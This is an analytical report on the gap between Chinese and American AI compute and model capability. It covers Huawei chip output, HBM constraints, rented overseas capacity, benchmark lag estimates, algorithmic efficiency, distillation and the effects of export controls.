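Labs differ in how much they depend on rented chips. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas Nvidia chips than other labs do. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all of this capacity could lengthen the gap between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year.

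Before the November rule on remote access, the Institute for Progress had expected rented capacity to reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. That now looks unlikely if the US government enforces the rule. ByteDance and Alibaba had also applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Southeast Asia, which would have doubled China's overseas capacity. The Bureau of Industry and Security returned the applications without a decision.

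### Huawei's output

Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's count of Chinese chips, or more than three-quarters. T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, has sold 470,000 chips, but they are so weak that they add only 70,500 H100-equivalents. Cambricon, Hygon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and several smaller companies make up the rest.

Estimates of how many chips Huawei made in 2025 differ by a factor of four. McGuire cites the US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 for the whole of China, and reports of 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites a SemiAnalysis projection of 805,000, and Epoch AI estimates 800,000. Much of the disagreement probably comes from stockpiled parts. Huawei had obtained 2.9 million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the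 calculations, from TSMC, and Chinese firms had bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted it. An estimate of what Chinese factories can make would leave out chips that Huawei assembled from these parts.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026. It based this estimate on the memory available for each type of chip, since Huawei can't finish a chip without memory. In the last column below, each Ascend 950 counts as 0.5 H100s and each 910C as 0.77.

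| Chip | Memory | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for the 5.9 million chips it expects Nvidia to make. Nvidia makes more chips, and each one does more:

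- number of chips: 5.9 million ÷ 1.5 million ≈ 3.9
- H100-equivalents per chip: 3.9 ÷ 0.59 ≈ 6.6
- total computing power: 3.9 × 6.6 ≈ 26

Huawei's output is therefore just under 4% of Nvidia's. Even if Epoch AI has overestimated Nvidia's output and underestimated Huawei's by as much as its error ranges allow, the share would be only 6%. McGuire used the two companies' published plans to estimate a share of under 3% in his central case for 2026 and about 4% if Huawei made two million chips.

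The gap between the chips is smaller per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that an Ascend 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the B300 gives about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more for much inference work.

### Why memory is the bottleneck now

During inference, a model first processes the prompt and then generates its answer one token at a time. Processing the prompt is mostly arithmetic, because the chip can handle many tokens at once. Generating the answer requires much more memory access, because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters again for each new token, and a chip with slow memory sits idle for most of that time.

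Huawei has designed its products around this difference. The 950PR and 950DT use the same processor, but the 950PR has slower memory, with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, and mainly handles prompts. The 950DT gets the scarce HBM and reaches 4 terabytes a second, about the same as an H100.

China's main maker of HBM is CXMT. At the end of 2025 it was starting 5,000 wafers of this memory a month, and SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Huawei is using up the stockpile of foreign HBM, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026, so its output might hardly grow even though Chinese memory production is rising fast. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

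The 1% scenario is probably too low a forecast of what China can make by itself, because it leaves out chips with slower memory. In 2026 the 950PR and the 950DTs with Chinese HBM add up to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's output. Huawei could keep making chips like the 950PR. Its published plans through 2029 don't include any, but it might change them if HBM stays scarce.

Smuggled memory would help Huawei more. If Huawei had ten times as much smuggled memory in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied, its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, still only 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion.

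### Why chip performance becomes the bottleneck by 2028

Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia and a Huawei that uses only Chinese HBM into two parts:

gap in computing power = gap in usable memory × gap in computing power per gigabyte of memory

| Year | Usable memory | Computing power per gigabyte | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73× | 2.7× | about 200× |
| 2028 | 11× | 9× | about 100× |

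The memory gap shrinks because CXMT will make more HBM and waste less of it. But Nvidia's newer chips have far more computing power per gigabyte, which widens Nvidia's lead on that measure. By 2028, an extra gigabyte of memory will therefore add much less computing power for Huawei than for Nvidia. Huawei does somewhat better when output is measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, reaching 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028.

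A chip designer can increase a chip's computing power by using smaller transistors, larger dies or more dies in one package. Huawei can do little to shrink its transistors because export controls keep its manufacturer, SMIC, from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines. TSMC can fit about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC can.

Larger dies bring a different problem. Defects fall at random over a silicon wafer, so the chance that a die has none drops exponentially with its area. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of the dies for a 137-square-millimetre phone chip work, the share for an 800-square-millimetre AI chip at the same defect density is

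0.7^(800 ÷ 137) ≈ 12%

This probably explains why Huawei cut its dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. It also partly explains why the 950 has a lower peak speed than the 910C.

Huawei plans to double performance with each of the next two generations, mostly by putting more silicon into each package. Nvidia is doing the same with better silicon. At 4-bit precision, Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950, and Nvidia's Rubin is about 17.5 times as fast. Huawei's first chip to come near Nvidia's B200 of late 2024 will be the Ascend 970, due at the end of 2028, so the lag is about four years.

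Huawei has since moved faster than Epoch AI assumed. ServerNews reports that the training version of Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960DT, will be available in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. If the chip doubles the 950's speed as planned, the gap with Rubin will be closer to 9 times than 17.5 times for most of 2027. Huawei would still need enough memory to build the chip in large numbers.

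Stacking processor dies could make up for some of the difference in transistor size. Huawei calls its method LogicFolding and is trying it on phone chips first, because they are small and run cool. The first AI chip to use it is due in 2030, about two years after Nvidia plans to ship its own stacked chips.

In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario, China expands its memory production 18-fold between 2026 and 2030, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be 14 to 20 times Huawei's 2026 output, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

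### What Chinese data centres look like

One of the largest known AI data centres in China is Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* puts the underlying chip counts at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes a site north-west of Beijing with almost exactly the same power supply but much less computing capacity.

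| Site | Chips | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910C and 910B | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 | 32,000 | 190 |
| Colossus 2 (Tennessee) | Mostly Nvidia Blackwell | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |

Zhangbei's total implies about 210,000 H20s, one in seven of all those sold to China.

Horinger had 7% of Colossus 2's capacity when Epoch AI published its analysis of the site in early November, but Colossus 2 has since grown and Horinger now has 5.5%. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, and Xataka reports a projection of about 151,000 for a sister campus at Wuhu by December 2027. The last building planned at Horinger would add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100-equivalents if, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei fills it with Ascend 950s.

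These sites have enough electricity but too few good chips. The three sites in Johor average at least two and a half times Horinger's capacity, so some of the best computing power available to Chinese companies is outside China.

### How far labs train on Chinese chips

Jensen Huang has argued that China can make up for weaker chips by using many more of them. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that a single total for computing power hides large differences in quality. The objection is strongest for training, where one slow machine can hold up thousands of others.

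Huawei has responded by connecting more chips closely. Its newest system is designed to link 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. In Nvidia's rack, any chip can reach any other at full speed. Huawei can't provide that for thousands of chips, so traffic between distant ones shares narrower links. Performance therefore depends on how well the software keeps related work close together. That software has been a weakness. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

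Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has had more success. It says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips without once having to go back to an earlier saved version. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether this was plausible. The model uses about 48 billion parameters for each token and Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens, so training took

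6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The chips had less than 80 gigabytes of memory each, which suggests they were Huawei's 910B or something similar. Training LongCat on 50,000 of them would take about 33 days at 30% utilisation, allowing for time lost to failures. The claim is therefore plausible, although Meituan hasn't published the training time. The model took about as much compute as the pre-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and about a fiftieth as much as Grok 4.

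DeepSeek itself uses Huawei's chips mostly for other work. According to a leaked transcript, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company had about 16,000 of them, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells. Cunningham calculates that they could plausibly handle DeepSeek's current inference and much of its post-training, but finds no proof that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on them. The company is now moving its software to Huawei's platform, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Freedom Bunker's *China's Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026) reports that in December 2026 DeepSeek also published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on the Ascend 950.

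Inference came first because Huawei's chips are less far behind Nvidia's there than in training. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of about three Ascend 950DTs in inference and eight to ten in training. Chips from different Chinese brands are also hard to combine in one training run, because each brand has its own software and network links. Global Times' *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* reports that a Chinese government research institute regards compatibility between chips as a major obstacle.

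Chinese labs could train a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. Cunningham estimates that K3's pre-training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming that Moonshot used as many tokens as Meituan. A cluster of 50,000 950DTs could do that in about 49 days, or up to 146 with delays. The final run might use only a fifth of the compute needed to develop such a model, so a lab would need 50,000 to 100,000 chips for much of a year. Huawei is making about 320,000 950DTs in 2026.

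The largest American training run, however, would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2026 if the fivefold trend continues. At the speed Cunningham estimates, finishing that run in nine months would require nearly two million 950DTs, more than all the AI chips that Huawei makes in 2026.

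## Why are Chinese models only months behind with so much less compute?

Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, took about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Grok 4, released two months earlier, took 33 times as much. Yet by most measurements from 2026, the best Chinese models are only four to nine months behind the best American ones. Much of this mismatch comes from comparing Chinese models' compute with that of the largest American models instead of the best ones. Chinese labs have probably made up most of the remaining difference by copying methods and training on the output of stronger models.

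### How far behind they are

Epoch AI compares models with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. The index uses item response theory, a method from school exams. In its simplest form, each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and

chance of solving the task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

Epoch AI used an index that estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results, so models can be compared even if they took different tests. It found that every leading model since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months, in data through December 2025.

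*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used the same index to compare open-weight and closed models from January to May 2026. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The average gap was 8 points. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points is about seven months of progress. This may differ from the paper's four months because the best score rises in jumps.

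CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, put DeepSeek-V4-Pro eight months behind the leading American models, about level with GPT-5. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked as good as American models only two months old. The two sets of results differed most on tasks that were hard to prepare for. On a mostly unpublished test of abstract reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 46% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 79%. On a public set of science questions, they scored 90% and 96%. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, but CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results.

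| Who measured it | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and US models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best open and closed models, January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Two Chinese open models on cyber tasks, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| scaling01, a pseudonymous analyst | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5–6 months |
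| Alexander Barry of Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks | 6–7 months |

The UK figure comes from Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026), which reports that the gap on narrow cyber tasks had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used different tests and a later model from the Chinese lab Z.ai (also called Zhipu), so the two results don't establish that the gap has grown again.

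Some tests make the gap look very small. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that the best Chinese model trailed by only 3% on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, with 81.1 points against 83.4. Scores near the top of a test have little room to differ, and the Chinese model still lost 14% more points. User votes can also hide differences in ability, because a vote on one reply is weak evidence of how well a model handles a day of work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings of 1,503 for Anthropic and 1,449 for Alibaba, so users would prefer Anthropic's model in about 58% of comparisons.

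In October 2026 the ranking firm Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index to give 60% of the weight to tests that are private or have hidden answers. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reports that the lead of the best closed model over the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. Leaked test questions explain only part of the change, because the new index also gives more weight to long agent tasks. By November the lead was 18 points, according to Tom's Hardware, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scoring 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scoring 47. The same article gives an estimate that the lag might be nine months if American labs stop rivals from training on their models' output.

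The lag also depends on when it is measured. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July but ninth by September, after American labs released newer models. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Kimi K3 was five to six months behind by the first measure. By the second, the trend in Chinese scores would reach the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after that model came out. The best-supported estimate of the present lag is six to nine months, because the shorter estimates rely more on public tests.

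### The largest models were not the best ones

Grok 4's training compute is a poor measure of the compute that Chinese labs had to match. The table gives Epoch AI's training compute estimates and index scores. The compute estimates for Grok 4, GPT-5, Qwen3-Max and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are speculative.

| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 130.0 |
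| DeepSeek-V3 (updated) | DeepSeek | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 136.5 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute. GPT-5 used 4.4 times as much compute as Qwen3-Max and 16 times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking. A tenfold gap is therefore a fairer starting point than a 33-fold one. It also fits the labs' budgets, since Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

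A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute should be only months behind. If each year the leader's compute grows fivefold and everyone's methods improve threefold, the lab would be about 10 months behind. But the compute used for the best-performing American models grew more slowly after GPT-4, by at most 1.6-fold a year, and at that rate it would be about 18 months behind. To be only eight months behind with a tenth of the compute, Chinese labs must have got between 1.6 and 3.5 times as much out of each operation as American labs did. This advantage still needs explaining, but it is far smaller than the comparison with Grok 4 suggests.

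### How better methods reduce the compute needed

One way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to pick a result and track the least compute needed to achieve it each year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) did this for image recognition. By 2019, developers could match AlexNet with 44 times less compute than it had used in 2012, so efficiency improved about 1.7-fold a year. This approach doesn't count the methods that first made a result possible, so it may strongly underestimate progress.

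*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a version of the formula for loss in which each parameter and each token counts for more every year. It estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. The uncertainty range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year, which includes Amodei's guess of fourfold. Estimates of this kind count all the progress that extra compute can't explain as better methods, even the part that comes from better training data.

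If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year, a result that needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today will need 5 × 10²⁵ in about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3). The same tenfold drop would take 3.9 years at a factor of 1.8 a year, and 1.4 years at a factor of 5.3.

Progress at these rates is too slow to explain Qwen3-Max. At a threefold annual improvement, Alibaba would have needed 3.2 years to match Grok 4 with 33 times less compute. Qwen3-Max came within about two points after two months. Epoch AI suspects that Grok 4 used its compute inefficiently.

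### Who gains from better methods

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects of better methods:

- **The access effect:** a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it.
- **The performance effect:** a given budget buys a better model, so developers who already had that level can go further.

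Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year. A developer with 10²⁶ FLOP can reach it now, one with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2.1 years, and one with 10²⁴ FLOP in 4.2 years. By the time the second developer reaches it, the first can do what would take 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, even if it has bought no more chips.

The access effect matters more when a fixed level of ability is enough. A criminal breaking into a badly defended company needs a model that can do the job, and the existence of better models makes little difference. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test of this kind, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed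 models had completed it before.

The performance effect matters more when rivals compete directly, for example to find a software flaw before the other side does. Kimi K3 was well behind in this area, taking full control of the target program in none of 41 tasks, while the strongest American models did so in 20 on average.

### Does a small lab get the full benefit?

These examples assume that a new method saves every lab the same share of its compute, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many of the gains from new methods appear mainly at large scale. Developers who kept increasing their compute have become tens of thousands of times more efficient, while small developers' gains from better methods have been closer in size to the gains from better hardware. For example, according to Epoch AI, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, saves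 a larger share of compute in larger training runs.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for a similar effect and found it negligible. It had to infer the effect from the published results of many different models, which makes small changes in the slope of a curve hard to detect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers the newer finding conclusive and gives an extreme version of it:

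capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. Suppose A rises from 10 to 100. For a lab with T = 100, A × T rises from 1,000 to 10,000, but a lab with T = 10 stays at 100 because it has too little compute to use the better methods. In that case, chip controls would deny Chinese labs most of the benefit of new methods as well as the chips.

Another explanation in the same paper is that labs may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were building ever larger models. A lab short of chips would look for different methods, as DeepSeek did with multi-head latent attention, which saves memory by compressing the model's record of earlier text. If such methods exist, the chip shortage holds Chinese labs back less than the extreme version implies.

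*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that extra compute brings diminishing returns, so even companies whose compute grows exponentially faster than their rivals' will eventually have little advantage. Suppose that ten times as much compute removes 30% of a model's avoidable loss, the part of its error that more compute can reduce. If the leader's avoidable loss is 0.20, a lab with a tenth of its compute has 0.29, a gap of 0.09. If both then increase their compute 100-fold, their avoidable losses fall to 0.10 and 0.14. The gap halves to about 0.04, although the leader still has ten times as much compute.

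The argument is weakest where it moves from loss to usefulness. A follow-up, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), finds that whether followers catch up depends on how one measures performance. Accuracy on a test can't exceed 100%, so on that measure they must eventually catch up. The length of task that a model can complete has no upper limit. Two models that get each step right 99.9% and 99.8% of the time would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the first would finish a 1,000-step task without error 37% of the time and the second only 14%. As labs turn to agents that work for hours, small differences in loss may matter more, so the argument for convergence is weaker for the most valuable uses.

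### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known case of a Chinese lab training a strong model with little compute. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, that comes to 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10²⁴.

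DeepSeek put the training cost at $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours of H800 time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That is about 57 days on its cluster of 2,048 chips. The figure excludes salaries, the cost of buying the hardware and, as DeepSeek pointed out, earlier research and experiments. The first 100,000-chip cluster cost roughly $55,000 a chip, including the data centre. At that price, 2,048 chips would cost about $110 million. Amodei cited unconfirmed reports that the company had 50,000 chips of that generation, worth around $1 billion.

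He also argued that DeepSeek-V3 was no more efficient than his fourfold trend predicted. He said that American models of similar quality were about a year older, and that DeepSeek-V3 was still somewhat worse, by the equivalent of a twofold difference in compute. On those figures, an eightfold saving would be normal. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 7.9 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, which is almost exactly that saving.

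But the index scores don't support the claim that DeepSeek-V3 was worse. Its March 2025 update scored 136.5, compared with 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine months earlier. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of 2.3 in nine months, so DeepSeek was ahead of the trend by a factor of 3.5. With Amodei's fourfold rate and his one-year difference, it was ahead by a factor of 2. The compute estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet could easily be wrong by more than that. DeepSeek-V3 was probably somewhat ahead of the trend, but it doesn't show that labs had stopped needing large amounts of compute.

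### Learning from the leaders

A lab that follows another needs less compute because it already knows what works. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built a similar program from limited public information, with perhaps half the compute. It scored 80% on a standard accuracy test, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Several labs also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek's R1, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and makes a speculative guess of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

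Chinese labs also learn from one another. Luong (2026) found in *Two Loops* that most of them publish their models' code and weights, and that developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. A lab can study or build on a rival's model instead of starting from scratch. This helps Chinese labs keep up, but American labs can read the same papers and download the same models.

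Distillation is different because it mainly helps the lab with the weaker model. It also takes little data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of the text used to pre-train a large model today. The results were good unless the smaller model was very small:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Maths test (MATH) | Science test (GPQA) |
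|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled model | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled model | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled model | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's ability in maths but less than half its science score, so a saving measured on one test can be misleading. Epoch AI concludes from patchy evidence that distillation reduces compute several-fold across a broad range of tasks, though probably not tenfold. This is enough to account for the extra factor of 1.6 to 3.5 that an eight-month lag requires.

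There is good evidence that Chinese labs use distillation, but not of how much it helps them. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's output. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which might amount to 100 billion tokens. The Korea Times reports that in September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency said Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models in "aggressive, malicious and targeted" campaigns. Several leading Chinese labs deny relying on distillation, according to Tom's Hardware.

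Distillation may also make the measured gap smaller than the real one. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model* argues that distilled models do better on tests and common tasks than on unusual ones. This would fit CAISI's results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but training aimed at well-known tests would produce the same pattern.

A lab can't overtake its rivals by imitating them, and the rivals can make imitation harder. American labs increasingly hide their models' reasoning, and Anthropic strengthened its defences in October 2026. American labs can also keep their best models private. To train a model that reasons well across many kinds of task, a lab still needs large-scale reinforcement learning, and it needs its own chips for that.

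Part of the explanation is simply that Chinese labs rent chips outside China. Rented chips provide about a third of the compute these labs can use to train leading models, so counting only the chips inside China overstates the gap. The November 2026 rule on remote access is a test of how much rented chips matter. Zhipu has already delayed releases because it has fewer advanced chips available, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware.

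### What the shortage still costs

Labs with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying other labs has not removed their need for research compute. If the benefits of many methods appear only at large scale, a lab with little compute may test a good idea and wrongly discard it. Many of the most important advances, including the transformer and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI, which had the most compute.

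The chip shortage also makes it harder for Chinese labs to hire. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that researchers at these labs are less free to try new ideas because they lack chips. Lower pay is another reason few researchers come back from the United States. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic.

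Estimates of pre-training compute miss a growing part of the compute gap between American and Chinese labs. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis projection that post-training would rise from about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pre-training would fall from 67% to 7%. A Chinese lab could match an American lab's pre-training compute and still have far less for reinforcement learning.

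Labs also need chips to serve users. CAISI found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests. Even at a low cost per task, though, a lab needs many chips to serve hundreds of millions of people. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The chip shortage is only one cause, since Chinese firms are also in a price war and offer many of their chatbots free. Lower revenue leaves them less money to buy or rent more compute.

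American labs can also run more copies of their best models to help with their research. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged this benefit to be noticeable at most, but expected it to grow within a few years. If it does, American labs could pull further ahead even if the ratio of American to Chinese compute stays the same.

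## Do chip controls speed up China's own chip industry?

The chip shortage that holds back Chinese AI labs helps Chinese chipmakers, because they can sell almost everything they make. Critics of the controls argue that the United States is gaining a few years while China builds an industry that American rules can't reach. The controls seem to have sped up China's replacement of many foreign chipmaking tools. But China can't yet replace the most important ones, lithography machines, which has kept it from making advanced AI chips cheaply or in large numbers.

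### The case that controls backfire

*Innovation under Pressure* (American Affairs, 2026), by the technology consultant Paul Triolo, gives the most detailed version of the argument that chip controls speed up China's chip industry. Before October 2022, Chinese chip factories (fabs) had little reason to buy Chinese tools, because the tools were worse and the fabs had to compete with foreign ones. Then US rules cut several fabs off from American suppliers, and they turned to the Chinese toolmakers Naura and AMEC. This gave the toolmakers experience in working factories, where engineers find faults that laboratory tests miss. Triolo expects that by 2028 every new Chinese fab will be able to get half its tools from Chinese suppliers, even without government support.

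The controls also give Chinese chip designers a protected market. *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) quotes the economist Haishi Li, who says these designers now "have the whole Chinese market". Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that China should stay reliant on American technology, according to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* (Hindustan Times). On this view, controls use up American leverage, because a threat to cut off supplies works only on a country that still needs them. The argument is also that American companies that lose Chinese customers have less money for research.

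CSIS, a Washington think tank, makes a similar case in *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. Triolo's *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* adds that the controls led Beijing to build its own export licensing system for rare earths, which American weapons makers need.

### Money, orders and growth

The Chinese government is spending heavily. The third phase of its main chip fund has 344 billion yuan ($47 billion), and a newer fund for chips, AI and similar technologies may raise up to 1 trillion yuan ($144 billion). Since late 2025, officials have also informally told chipmakers that at least half the tools in new factories should be Chinese. They usually reject plans that fall short, but make exceptions for advanced chips. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) describes a similar instruction to data centres to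 buy more than half their chips from Chinese companies.

Chinese companies supply a growing share of China's AI chips. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, down 44% from a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026). The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. But market share is weak evidence that controls speed up China's chip industry, because the Chinese share rises whenever imports fall, even if Chinese companies make no more chips than before.

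Company results also need careful interpretation. The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m* reports that revenue at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, grew 34% in a year and that its factories ran at 97% of capacity, but consumer electronics brought in the largest share of that revenue. The memory maker CXMT increased its revenue more than sevenfold, and its share of world sales of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, rose from 5% to 9%. Most of that growth came from a worldwide memory shortage. The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026) reports that operating profit at South Korea's SK Hynix also rose more than sevenfold.

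CXMT's profits still matter for the future. It held 285 billion yuan in cash at the end of September, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT reports quarterly profit after Asia's biggest IPO this year* (2026). That is more than four-fifths the size of the state chip fund's third phase, and CXMT can't spend it on American tools.

### Self-sufficiency was already the plan

China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* describes state lithography programmes that began in 2002 and 2008, and a 2015 plan that made the most advanced machines a national goal. The Cipher Brief cites an industry estimate that puts China's state support for chips from 2014 to 2030 at well over $150 billion. Bresnick argues that China has long bought the best foreign chips while developing its own. He thinks a pause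 in the controls would not change its leaders' plans, because they expect that Washington could cut them off at any time.

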